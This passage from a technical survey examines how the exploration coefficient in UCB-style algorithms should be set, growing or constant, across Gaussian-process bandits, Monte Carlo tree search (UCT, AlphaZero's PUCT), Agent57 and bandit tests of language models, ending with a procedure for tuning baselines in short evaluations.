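Mandl and Kekkonen don't claim that a constant coefficient brings average regret to zero when the objective stays the same. That can't be true for every kernel, because a kernel that treats the points as unrelated gives an ordinary bandit, where a constant coefficient can leave the algorithm choosing a suboptimal point forever. For linear functions on smoothly curved sets, Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that any fixed coefficient works. The work described here leaves open whether the squared exponential kernel shares enough information between points for a similar result.

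A constant β can fail even with a smooth kernel. A region far from all the data has mean 0 and width 1, so its score is β. After finding a value reliably above β, the player never samples that region, even if it contains the maximum. With β = 2 and a thousand such regions, the maximum is typically about 3.2, but the player may settle for a value just above 2. In the test by Srinivas and colleagues, the interval is five lengthscales long, so after a few evaluations no region is that far from the data.

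For a finite set, we can calculate how much a constant could lose. The maximum can exceed the highest score only if the value at the best point exceeds that point's own score. Adding up the average excess at every point shows that the expected regret in a round is at most

$$\beta\,w_t+h(\beta)\sum_{x\in D}w(x),$$

where $w_t$ is the width of the chosen point, $w(x)$ is the width at $x$, and $h(\beta)$ is the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds β, counting zero when it doesn't. With 1,000 points and widths of at most 1, the second term is at most 0.0071 per round for β = 4. That adds at most 0.7 over 100 rounds, so a constant of 4 is provably good enough for a run of that length, while the schedule rises from 4.4 to 6.2. Over a million rounds, the same term could add about 7,100.

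For β = 3, the second term can be as large as 0.38 per round, and for β = 2 it can be 8.5, which is useless as a guarantee. But the calculation adds up the errors at all the points as though they never overlapped. Neighbouring points on a smooth function have nearly the same value, so 1,000 points may behave more like ten, in which case the term for β = 2 would be about 0.08 per round. This may explain why small constants do well in practice, though the argument is rough.

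### Sets too large for the budget

In some problems, the player can test only a tiny fraction of the points and cannot expect to find the best one. Wüthrich, Schölkopf and Krause (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains*, asked how good a value the player can still expect to find. They assumed noiseless evaluations and measured only the best value found, which is a simple-regret goal.

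Their rule is a two-sided version of UCB that searches for the maximum and minimum together. In each round, the player picks the point whose confidence bound extends furthest above the highest value so far or furthest below the lowest. For a set of N points, the coefficient is fixed at $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ throughout the run, which is 3.7 for 1,000 points and 9.6 for $10^{20}$. This value suits the problem because the largest of N independent standard normal values is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Unexplored points therefore stay worth trying until the player has found a value about as high as the set is likely to contain.

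Wüthrich and colleagues prove a lower bound on the ratio between the expected best value found and the expected maximum. The bound holds for any kernel if the prior mean is zero and there are at least 500 evaluations. For long runs with $T$ evaluations and $N$ points, the ratio is at least about $\sqrt{\ln T/\ln N}$, and no rule can do better when the points are independent. The exact bound is about 39% with a million points and 1,000 evaluations, and about 40% with $10^{20}$ points and a million evaluations.

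A player who ignores the kernel can't match this. If the function is zero everywhere except at one point, such a player finds that point with probability only about T/N. The regret bound of Srinivas and colleagues doesn't help either, because it is useful only once the player has enough evaluations to reduce the uncertainty over the whole function.

The proof depends on treating high and low values alike. Wüthrich and colleagues leave open whether the same guarantee holds for ordinary UCB, which looks only for the maximum.

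## Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

The arms so far had fixed average rewards, except for the drifting objectives in Gaussian-process models. In game-playing programs and deep reinforcement learning, an action's value depends on what the player does afterwards, so estimates change as the player improves. This affects both growing and constant coefficients.

### UCT

Monte Carlo tree search picks a move by simulating many possible continuations and storing the results in a tree, where each node is a position and each branch is a move. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes the four stages of a simulation:

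1. Starting from the current position (the root), the program repeatedly picks a move by some rule until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It adds a new position to the tree.
3. It estimates the value of that position, either by playing the game out quickly or by asking a neural network.
4. It updates the average value and the visit count of every move on the path.

The first stage needs a rule for picking moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed UCT ("UCB applied to trees"), which treats every node as a separate bandit. The arms are the moves, and the reward is everything the player collects from that node onwards. The bonus is

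$$2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},$$

where t is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the program has chosen the move there. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt2$ this is the UCB1 bonus. Each node has its own clock, so if the root has had 10,000 visits and a node deep in the tree has had 20, UCB1's coefficient is 8.6 at the root and 4.9 at the deeper node.

If a game has D steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the total can reach D, so the theory multiplies the bonus by D. In their experiments on random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári instead raised $\ln t/n$ to a power that is 1/2 at the root and approaches 1 near the end of the game, which shrinks the bonus of well-tried moves deep in the tree. UCT then needed about $B^{D/2}$ simulations to find the right move, where B is the number of moves per position. Alpha-beta search, the classic method for such games, needs a similar number.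 In a sailing problem with changing winds, they multiplied the bonus by 10 as a rule of thumb.

### Why a logarithmic bonus is not enough

Suppose the program must choose between moves A and B, and B always gives a reward of 0.5. Move A leads to a position with ten follow-up moves, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the others 0, so A is worth 1 with best play. The rewards have no noise, and the program tries every follow-up once before it repeats any.

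With a constant coefficient of 2 worst-case widths, A's bonus after n visits is $1/\sqrt n$. After eight visits, A has at most one win, so its average is at most 0.125 and its score at most 0.48. B's score never drops below 0.5, so A never gets a ninth visit, even without bad luck.

UCT's growing bonus brings the program back to A. If the winning follow-up is the last one tried, the program reaches it after about 50 simulations. A's average is then 0.1 and its upper confidence bound is 0.99, still below its true value of 1. The bound fails even though there is no noise, because the average includes the follow-ups that the program tried while it was still learning. In a longer search, the winning follow-up gets most of the visits and A's average rises towards 1.

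Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for this drift by assuming that each move's expected average reward eventually converges. They also assumed that large deviations from the expected average are exponentially rare, as they are for independent rewards, and argued that this property carries over from each level of the tree to the one above. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the proof is incomplete because one step needs an independence condition that doesn't hold. The conclusion is also doubtful, because the rewards at an upper node come from UCB rules further down, and Salomon and Audibert proved that such anytime rules can have large regret much more often than exponential tails would allow.

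Shah and colleagues therefore assume weaker tails. The probability that the sum of a move's first n rewards strays from its long-run value by more than $z\sqrt n$ is at most $b/z^\xi$, for some constants b and ξ. To keep the failure probability at $t^{-\alpha}$, the player must set $z = (b\,t^\alpha)^{1/\xi}$, so the coefficient grows like a power of t instead of like $\sqrt{\ln t}$. Their proof needs a power of at least 1/4, which gives the bonus

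$$b^{1/\xi}\,\frac{t^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Between rounds 100 and 10,000, this coefficient rises by a factor of 3.2, while $\sqrt{\ln t}$ rises by a factor of 1.4.

With this bonus, an inferior move gets about $\sqrt t$ visits instead of about $\ln t$. These make up about $1/\sqrt t$ of the node's $t$ visits and lower its average by an amount of the same order. Shah and colleagues prove that after $n$ simulations the expected estimate at the root is off by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, plus a term for errors in the evaluations at the bottom of the tree. Kocsis and Szepesvári had claimed an error of order $\ln n/n$.

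The new guarantee covers trees of fixed depth with deterministic moves. The tail bounds weaken with each level up the tree, so the exponent ξ must exceed 8 for moves at the root, 36 one level down and 148 two levels down. Bounded, independent rewards satisfy any of these requirements, but only with a larger constant b. The theorem therefore supports a growing coefficient but does not determine how large it should be in a deep tree.

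### The AlphaZero rule

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned these games by playing against itself. A neural network evaluates each position and also gives every move a prior, which is the probability that the move is a good choice. The program then picks the move with the highest sum of average value and

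$$C(N)\,P\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n},$$

where P is the move's prior, n is its number of visits and N is the total number of visits to all moves at that node. The rule is known as PUCT. The appendix of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, gives the coefficient as

$$C(N) = 1.25 + \ln\frac{N+19652+1}{19652}.$$

A member of the AlphaZero team posted the same two constants in *Alphazero news*, a thread on a chess programming forum. The last column of the table shows the bonus for an untried move with a prior of 1%. Values lie between 0 and 1.

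| Visits N | C(N) | $\sqrt N$ | Bonus of the untried 1% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 800 | 1.29 | 28 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 1.66 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 49,000 | 2.50 | 221 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.20 | 1,000 | 52 |

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. Over such a search, C(N) rises by only 3% while $\sqrt N$ rises 28-fold, so the bonus of a move that is not being visited grows almost entirely because of $\sqrt N$. In matches, the program searched about 60,000 positions per second in chess, so C at the root could more than double within a second. The logarithm in C matters in those longer searches, though still much less than $\sqrt N$.

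AlphaZero can still miss a good move in a short search. In MuZero's version, an untried move starts with a value of 0, so after 800 simulations the program will have tried a move with a prior of 1% only if the best score has dropped below about 0.36. By about 5,000 visits, the move's bonus alone exceeds any possible value, so the program must try it. In training, AlphaZero also gave unlikely moves an extra chance by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%.

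In the example with ten follow-ups, suppose the network gives equal priors and no other useful information. PUCT reaches the last follow-up after about 85 simulations. It then plays the winning follow-up almost every time, because the 1/n factor makes the bonuses on the losing ones small, and A's score starts to rise immediately.

### What the AlphaZero coefficient means in widths

The PUCT bonus falls like $1/n$ in a move's visit count $n$, while a width falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bonus measured in widths shrinks as the program visits the move. For a move with a 10% prior after 800 simulations, the bonus is 3.6 worst-case widths at one visit, 2.1 at ten and 0.7 at a hundred. Simchi-Levi and colleagues' bonus for avoiding very large regret has nearly the same shape.

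Shah and colleagues note that the bonus in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, scales like $t^{1/2}/n$ and is qualitatively similar to their own $t^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. Constants aside, it is the square of theirs. Under both rules, the number of visits to an inferior move grows like the square root of the total. For PUCT, this number is about $C P\sqrt N/\Delta$, or 36 for a move with a 10% prior and a gap of 0.1 in a search of 800 simulations. A UCB rule with $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ worst-case widths would need about 330 visits to rule out the same move, which is far too many when a position has thirty legal moves.

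The theoretical justification came later. Weichart describes PUCT as a rule that its designers found by experiment, and reports that Grill and others explained it in 2020. They showed that the visits approximately follow the policy with the highest average value minus a penalty for straying from the prior. The weight of the penalty is

$$\frac{C(N)\sqrt N}{K+N},$$

where K is the number of moves. With thirty moves, the weight falls from 0.11 at 50 visits to 0.044 at 800. The coefficient therefore sets how much evidence the program needs before it overrules the network, and the slow growth of C keeps the network's influence alive a little longer.

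The two constants have little published support. Charles University's lecture slides *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) note that the AlphaZero paper gives no experiments for them. Silver and colleagues do report tuning AlphaGo Zero's settings by Bayesian optimisation and reusing them for all three games, except for the exploration noise and the learning rates.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on the same ideas, first used a constant of 3.4. According to *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), its developers switched to the growing form after the AlphaZero paper came out, with a default base of 19652. They gave AlphaZero's starting value as 2.5, presumably because their values run from −1 to 1, which doubles the scale. They set their own default to 3.0 because 2.5 slowed the program down.

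### How current systems set the constant

In UCT, the "exploration constant" usually means the number in front of $\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, so even when it is fixed, the coefficient on $1/\sqrt{n}$ grows with $t$. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, studied the effect of using the same constant across games whose scores range from one digit to four. The search picks moves almost uniformly if the constant is much larger than the values in the tree, and becomes greedy if it is much smaller.

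One recommended setting for the exploration constant is twice the standard deviation of all the estimated move values in the tree. On a wide range of planning problems and two-player games, this setting did better than any single fixed number, and the rule also beat a fixed number when both were tuned for each task. This standard deviation measures how much the moves differ from each other, not how noisy each estimate is, so the 2 does not mean two confidence widths.

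MuZero handles the same problem by rescaling values to [0, 1] using the lowest and highest values found in the tree. Schmöcker and colleagues argue that this range is sensitive to outliers and can keep widening as the tree grows, whereas the standard deviation stabilizes.

Other recent work mostly picks the constant by trial. *DyRo-MCTS* (2025), a search method for scheduling factory jobs, compares constants of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and finds 3 the best. Only 0, which removes exploration, did worse than the learned policies the search was meant to improve. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) uses PUCT to choose a machine-learning model and its settings, with a default constant of $\sqrt2$. Intermediate values gave stable results on ten datasets. PUCT had an average rank of 1.65, against 2.50 for Thompson sampling and 2.90 for UCT,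 so the choice of rule seems to matter more than a moderate change in the constant.

*Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) tunes the constant separately for each board game and for one-second and ten-second searches. This is sensible because a constant that suits a short search may explore too little or too much in a longer one.

Weichart instead changes the width. His starting point is an older bonus called UCB-V,

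$$\sqrt2\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1+n}}+\frac{3\ln N}{1+n},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results seen for that move. The first term is the familiar $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ widths, with an estimated σ in place of the worst case. The second guards against a σ that looks small only because there are few results. Weichart adds priors to this bonus, and in a PUCT-like version called PUCT-V he also replaces $\sqrt{\ln N/(1+n)}$ in the first term with $\sqrt N/(1+n)$.

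He tested the new rules on two-armed bandits with 400,000 pulls, on artificial trees with 1,000 simulations and on small Atari-style games with 64 simulations per move. The new rules matched or beat the versions without variance estimates. In the Atari-style games, PUCT-V beat PUCT on the two games with randomness and performed about the same on the deterministic ones.

Some of that gain may come from a larger bonus rather than from using the variance. With these constants, the second term of PUCT-V at 64 visits is $12.5P/(1+n)$, compared with about $10P/(1+n)$ for the whole PUCT bonus. For values in [0, 1], the second term stays larger than the variance term until about 800 visits.

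### Bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the value of each action from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. Almost every screen is new, so exact visit counts are of little use. Count-based methods instead estimate a count n by grouping similar states or by modeling how familiar a state looks. They add $\beta/\sqrt n$ to the reward, with a constant β, much as MBIE-EB does with exact counts. Because the bonus is part of the reward, the player learns to make several moves in a row to reach an unfamiliar place.

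Ensemble methods train several networks with different random starting weights or training data, and use the spread of their predictions as the width. If five networks predict values of 4.0, 4.4, 5.0, 5.6 and 6.0 for an action, the mean is 5.0 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so a coefficient of 2 gives a score of 6.5. The spread isn't a true standard error, because networks trained on the same data can make similar wrong predictions, and then no sensible coefficient makes the bound valid.

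A growing coefficient would change little in either case. Between a million and a billion steps, $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ rises from 5.3 to 6.4, about 22%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the width.

The argument for a growing coefficient is also weaker when a neural network estimates the values. In an ordinary bandit with a constant coefficient, a neglected arm's score stays fixed. A neural network shares weights between actions and states, so training on one action changes the estimates of others. A neglected action's estimate can therefore rise enough that the player tries it again, but it can also fall, so a retry isn't guaranteed.

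Confidence bounds are less reliable in tree search and deep reinforcement learning than in a bandit, so a logarithm doesn't make them valid. Suppose a player tried an action 1,000 times early in training, when it played badly after taking that action. The low average describes the old policy, but the count makes the estimate look precise, and the bonus has shrunk to about 3% of its starting size. Raising the coefficient by 22% doesn't correct the outdated estimate. Discounting old data or keeping a bonus that doesn't vanish is more useful.

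### Agent57

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) does both. Its agent was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a widely used test set. Two earlier agents, R2D2 and MuZero, had beaten it on 52 and 51 games.

The agent gets an extra reward for novelty, which is the product of two factors. The first measures how different a screen is from those seen earlier in the same episode, and it fades within the episode. The second measures novelty over the whole of training and fades slowly, but it is kept between 1 and 5. The total bonus never disappears permanently, because screens count as novel again in each new episode.

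Agent57 uses 32 coefficients on this reward instead of one, ranging from 0 to 0.3 and held constant throughout training. Each belongs to a separate policy with its own discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Policies with small coefficients mainly pursue the game score and give later rewards more weight than policies with large coefficients, which explore more. All the policies learn from shared experience, so a policy with a coefficient of 0 can learn to collect rewards that an exploratory policy found.

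A bandit then decides which of the 32 policies to run in each episode, using the episode's game score as the reward. The best policy changes as the networks learn, so old scores mislead. Badia and colleagues first describe the textbook solution, sliding-window UCB, which uses only the last τ episodes to calculate each arm's average and count. Its bonus is

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\min(k-1,\tau)}{N_\tau}},$$

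where k is the episode and $N_\tau$ is the number of times the player chose the arm within the window. The logarithm stops growing once the window is full. With τ = 160, the factor $\sqrt{\ln\min(k-1,\tau)}$ levels off at 2.25. A neglected arm still comes back, because its old pulls drop out of the window and $N_\tau$ falls. Its bonus doubles when its count drops from four to one.

Agent57 uses an even simpler bonus with no logarithm, $\beta/\sqrt{N_\tau}$ with β = 1, and its bandit picks a policy at random in half of the episodes. The main text gives a window of 160 episodes. A table of settings gives 90, which may be an error because the values that Badia and colleagues tried in their search started at 160. With a window of 160, the random choices alone give each of the 32 policies about 2.5 pulls per window.

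Those random choices probably do most of the exploring. Badia and colleagues describe the bandit's reward as the undiscounted game score and don't mention rescaling it. Any arm pulled at least once in the window has a bonus of at most 1 point. That can matter in Pong, where Agent57 averages about 21 points, but it is negligible in Seaquest, where Agent57 averages almost a million.

Agent57 picks its policy at random in half of the training episodes, but low-scoring training episodes still provide data, and the reported results come from separate test episodes. A second bandit chooses the policy for those tests. It picks the one with the highest average over a much longer window of 3,600 episodes, and picks at random only 1% of the time. Badia and colleagues tested several window lengths and random-choice rates but list no alternatives to β = 1, so Agent57's scores are weak evidence for that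 particular constant.

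## Choosing and reporting the coefficient in short evaluations

Simulated bandits give clearer evidence about the coefficient than Agent57's game scores, because the experimenter knows the true means and can repeat a run thousands of times.

### Simulated bandits

Auer and colleagues used seven problems with rewards of 0 or 1, three with two arms and four with ten. The best arm led the next one by 0.1 to 0.3. They averaged 100 runs of 100,000 plays each. They first searched for good parameter values on one two-armed problem, with means of 0.9 and 0.8. Values that were too small made regret grow in proportion to time, while values that were too large kept the growth logarithmic but made it much steeper. UCB1-Tuned, which has no parameter to set, did about as well as a carefully tuned ε-greedy rule on most of the problems.

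A hundred runs are too few to measure a rare lock-in. With means of 0.9 and 0.6, one run that is stuck on the worse arm from the start loses about 30,000 over 100,000 steps, which adds 300 to the average regret. UCB1's entire regret bound at this length is about the same, 308.

Salomon and Audibert varied ρ in the bonus $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/N}$, where the critical value of ρ is 1/2, and ran 100,000 simulations for each setting. In runs of up to $10^8$ rounds, values of ρ from 0.2 to just under 0.5 usually gave lower regret than 0.5 itself, although each of these values must eventually give regret that grows like a power of T on some problems. The penalty for a small ρ became visible only at about 0.1. Measured in worst-case widths, ρ = 0.2 corresponds to a coefficient of 2.4 at round 1,000 and 3.8 at round $10^8$, while ρ = 0.1 corresponds to 1.7 and 2.7.

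On easy problems, such as those where the best arm's reward is constant, regret rose steadily with ρ, so the least exploration was best. On hard problems, where the best arm's reward is sometimes below the second-best arm's mean, regret fell and then rose as ρ increased. The best ρ also depended on the goal. For a player who wants to limit regret in an unlucky run, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 could help a lot on hard problems and hurt a lot on easy ones.

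*Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, by Kuleshov and Precup, reports experiments that varied the number of arms and the noise. They drew the arms' means at random between 0 and 1, used Gaussian rewards, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. The table gives the total regret of the two UCB rules.

| Arms | UCB1, σ = 0.1 | UCB1-Tuned, σ = 0.1 | UCB1, σ = 1 | UCB1-Tuned, σ = 1 |
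|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.8 | 5.2 | 20.4 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 67.4 | 17.5 | 69.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 127 | 34.0 | 128 | 63.7 |
| 50 | 296 | 120 | 297 | 147 |

UCB1's regret hardly changes with the noise level σ because its bonus doesn't depend on σ. At round 1,000, the bonus is 37 standard errors of an arm's estimated mean when σ = 0.1 and 3.7 when σ = 1.

In runs this short, UCB1-Tuned's variance estimate is usually at its cap, and with σ = 1 it always is. At the cap, the rule is UCB1 with a bonus 2.8 times smaller. With σ = 1, that bonus is 1.3 true widths at round 1,000, far below the critical rate. By the same waiting-time argument as before, its regret grows as about $T^{0.875}$ on the worst problems. With two arms, UCB1-Tuned already does worse than UCB1 after 1,000 rounds. With five or more arms it does better, because it explores every inferior arm less, but in a much longer run it should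 do worse there too.

Kuleshov and Precup's main conclusion is that simple heuristics beat theoretically sound algorithms in most settings. The best heuristic was usually Boltzmann exploration, which picks each arm with probability proportional to $e^{\hat\mu/\tau}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the arm's estimated mean reward and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. But they tuned τ separately for every combination of arms and noise, while standard UCB1 has nothing to tune. A fairer test would also have tuned the coefficient on UCB1's bonus.

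They also found that a badly tuned algorithm had about 20% more regret on average, and sometimes far more. With ten arms and σ = 0.01, the best temperature they tried was 0.001, which gave a regret of 4.2. With σ = 1, the same temperature was the second worst of six, with a regret of 113 compared to 88 for the best.

### UCB as a reference for language models

Some studies have a language model play a bandit and compare it with UCB to test whether the model explores sensibly. The comparison depends on the UCB coefficient, which these studies usually set without tuning.

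In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a prompt describing a bandit problem and the results so far, and asked the model to choose the next arm. Their main problem had five arms with rewards of 0 or 1. One arm had a mean reward of 0.6 and the other four had means of 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, with a few checks at 200 and 500.

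Their UCB baseline used the bonus $\sqrt{C/N}$ with C = 1. They note that in theory C should be of order log T, but they justify using a constant because it performed well in earlier work. In the notation used here, C = 1 is a constant coefficient of 2 worst-case widths.

The next table shows how much this choice matters over 100 rounds. It gives the number of pulls at which all five arms have equal scores, ignoring noise. The last column, one of the study's measures, is the least-pulled arm's share of pulls multiplied by the number of arms. A value near 1 means the player pulls all arms about equally often.

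| Rule | Coefficient at round 100 | Pulls of the best arm | Regret | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, C = 1 | 2.0 | 62 | 7.5 | 0.47 |
| $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ widths | 3.0 | 48 | 10 | 0.65 |
| UCB1 | 6.1 | 32 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Every arm equally often | | 20 | 16 | 1 |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues count a model as failing if it keeps choosing all arms about equally often. At 100 rounds, UCB1 itself would nearly fail by this standard, so the same model would look much better compared with UCB1 than with C = 1.

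The constant is a reasonable choice at these lengths. For Gaussian noise of the same size, the leading-order estimate is that the constant breaks even with $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ at about 13,000 rounds. Lock-in is even rarer with rewards of 0 or 1. For the best arm's score to fall below 0.4, the arm must return 0 on each of its first seven pulls or do almost as badly over a longer start. The chance of this is about 0.2%, or roughly two of the baseline's 1,000 runs.

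With only 10 or 20 runs per set-up, the models' total rewards were too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones. The study therefore relied on suffix failures, runs in which the player never picks the best arm after a given round, usually the halfway point. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a suffix failure in more than 60% of its 20 runs of 500 rounds. The only set-up that succeeded on the main problem gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's average and a request to reason step by step. Current models may do better than these 2023 models, but the measure is still useful because it detects lock-ins in short runs, before they have lowered the average reward much.

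A growing coefficient complicates the measure, because a suffix failure may then be only a long wait and not a permanent lock-in.

Judging exploration from single decisions is even less reliable. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave UCB and the models 30-round histories and asked for one more choice. One measure of how often UCB picked a neglected arm was 0.46 when the histories came from random play and 0.09 when they came from UCB itself.

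*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the slot machines with other language models. One model had to pass arithmetic questions to either of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The experiment had 30 runs of 50 rounds. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to send nearly every question to one peer, often the worse one. The UCB reference used the bonus $\sqrt{\ln t/N}$, so its coefficient was $2\sqrt{\ln t}$. At round 50 this was 4.0, twice the constant in the 2024 study.

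Fifty rounds are too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.1. Even if the player asked each peer 25 questions, the worse peer would have the higher average about 24% of the time. Without noise, the UCB reference would send only about 31 of the 50 questions to the better peer.

Mean regret is nearly useless here. A player who picks a peer by coin flip and never switches has a regret of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. A player who alternates between the peers also has a regret of 2.5 but never gets stuck. Choi and colleagues report histograms of choices, which clearly distinguish these two players.

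A further experiment, using Qwen2.5-7B and peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, measures the lock-in rate as well as the regret. The lock-in rate is the share of runs in which the model picks the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who chooses | Lock-in rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from the prompt alone | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| The model, given the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
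| The model, given scores from a calculator | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB1 directly | 0.0% | 9.8 |

The model followed the UCB scores well when they were computed for it, but it couldn't reliably apply the formula itself. A regret of 20 at a gap of 0.2 means 100 questions to the worse peer, so these figures can't describe single runs of 50 rounds and are hard to compare with the main test. The lock-in measure is also looser than suffix failure, because a player choosing at random would count as locked in 38% of the time.

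Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Every model they studied was worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting existing data, even on nonlinear problems. The models did help with exploration when there were very many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates. A UCB rule could then run on that short list, which takes far fewer pulls to explore.

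### UCB inside language-model systems

MACE, proposed by Choi and colleagues, uses LinUCB to choose which peer an agent should consult, based on nine features such as how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own. The coefficient α stays constant during a run, but the regret bound of order $\sqrt T\log T$ applies when α is chosen for the run length $T$ and grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$. The runs lasted between 297 and 1,500 steps, and the features changed from one question to the next. Short runs and changing features both favour a small constant, because varying contexts can provide some of the exploration. MACE had lower regret than random choice, while language models that chose peers by themselves did worse than random when each agent held different documents.

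Verma, Anand and Ranu (2026), in *BALLAD*, use a horizon rule on purpose. BALLAD works inside a search that asks language models to write heuristics, short programs for hard problems such as planning delivery routes or packing bins. At each step it must choose which of four models to call. Its score for a model has three parts:

1. an estimate of the best heuristics the model tends to produce, in place of an average;
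2. credit for earlier heuristics by that model that other models later improved;
3. the bonus $\beta\sqrt{\ln T/N}$, with β = 1 and T = 1,000.

Verma and colleagues chose ln T because the budget is known in advance and they wanted most of the exploration to happen early. They also tested ln t. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best heuristic's cost over three runs, where lower is better.

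| Problem | Bonus with ln T | Bonus with ln t |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 6.233 ± 0.056 | 6.251 ± 0.024 |
| Vehicle routing | 10.685 ± 0.075 | 10.677 ± 0.069 |
| Online bin packing | 1.483 ± 0.276 | 2.124 ± 0.509 |
| Average | 6.134 | 6.351 |

Their conclusion that the fixed-horizon bonus consistently does better is too strong. Online bin packing accounts for nearly all of the difference in the average, and the gap there is less than two standard errors. On vehicle routing, the ln t bonus does slightly better. Choosing a model at random averaged 6.378, only 0.24 worse than the full method, so three runs are too few to establish which bonus is better.

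Their explanation that a growing bonus explores too much in the last rounds doesn't fit the formulas. Because $\sqrt{\ln t}$ never exceeds $\sqrt{\ln T}$ during the run, the growing bonus is never larger than the horizon rule's for the same number of pulls. At round 100, the horizon rule's bonus is 22% larger. If $\ln T$ does help, it is probably because it explores earlier.

The value of β probably matters more than the choice between t and T. Verma and colleagues tuned three other settings and left β at 1, a default from preliminary experiments. BALLAD adds the bonus to raw scores, whose scale differs greatly between problems. If all four models get equal shares of the budget, the bonus at the end is 0.17. On a graph-matching problem, the four models' average results when used alone range from 4.79 to 4.95, a spread about as large as the bonus. On offline bin packing they range from 205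 to 216, so the bonus is negligible. BALLAD kept using all four models until the end on the graph problem but settled on two for offline bin packing. The size of the bonus relative to the scores may explain part of that difference.

No regret theorem covers BALLAD because its rewards are neither independent nor stationary. Each model's output becomes part of the prompt for the next call, and the scores drift as the heuristics improve. The coefficient β therefore has to be chosen by experiment, most naturally by a sweep on each problem.

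### Tuned at one length, used at another

A coefficient tuned on short runs can be badly wrong for long ones. The next table extends the earlier leading-order estimate of regret for two arms with σ = 1 and a gap of 0.5. The last column uses the growing coefficient.

| Rounds | Constant 2 | Constant 2.5 | Constant 3 | Constant 3.5 | $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 13 | 18 | 25 | 21 |
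| 1,000 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 28 | 20 | 25 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 822 | 168 | 42 | 27 | 46 |

The best constant in the table rises by half a width with each row. Someone who tunes at 1,000 rounds would pick 2.5, which has six times the regret of 3.5 over 100,000 rounds. Using 3.5 for only 1,000 rounds does much less harm, raising regret from 14 to 25.

Comparisons between methods go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new exploration method is no better than UCB with a constant of 2, and is tested for 200 rounds against UCB with $\sqrt{2\ln t}$. The new method has a regret of 10 and the baseline 21, so it seems to halve regret. Over 100,000 rounds, it would have 18 times the baseline's regret. Comparing it to UCB with a tuned constant would have shown at 200 rounds that it adds nothing.

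A badly chosen coefficient can also make a comparison misleading. The 200-round tests in *Not all uncertainty is alike* used a baseline coefficient of 2, which was two to four times the best value, so part of any advantage over that baseline may come from its poor tuning.

### A procedure for short evaluations

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a new method with UCB over 500 rounds on problems like the one with five arms and a gap of 0.2.

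1. Estimate the break-even length. This needs the smallest gap that matters, the noise and the number of arms. For a constant of 2, the estimate here is about 13,000 rounds, so a constant is a sensible baseline at 500. If the planned length is close to the estimate or above it, the baseline should use $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ or $\sqrt{2\ln t}$.

2. Tune on separate problems. They should have the same length, noise and number of arms as the test problems, but newly drawn means. The baseline and the new method should get the same number of tuning attempts. Tuning on the test problems themselves favours whichever method has more settings to adjust.

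3. Sweep the coefficient and report the whole curve. For 500 rounds, the constants 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 are a reasonable range, and $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ is 3.5. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did something similar for ε-greedy. They varied ε and plotted how often the rule abandoned the best arm against how evenly it spread its pulls. The same plot for UCB would show whether a new method beats every coefficient or only the one in the baseline.

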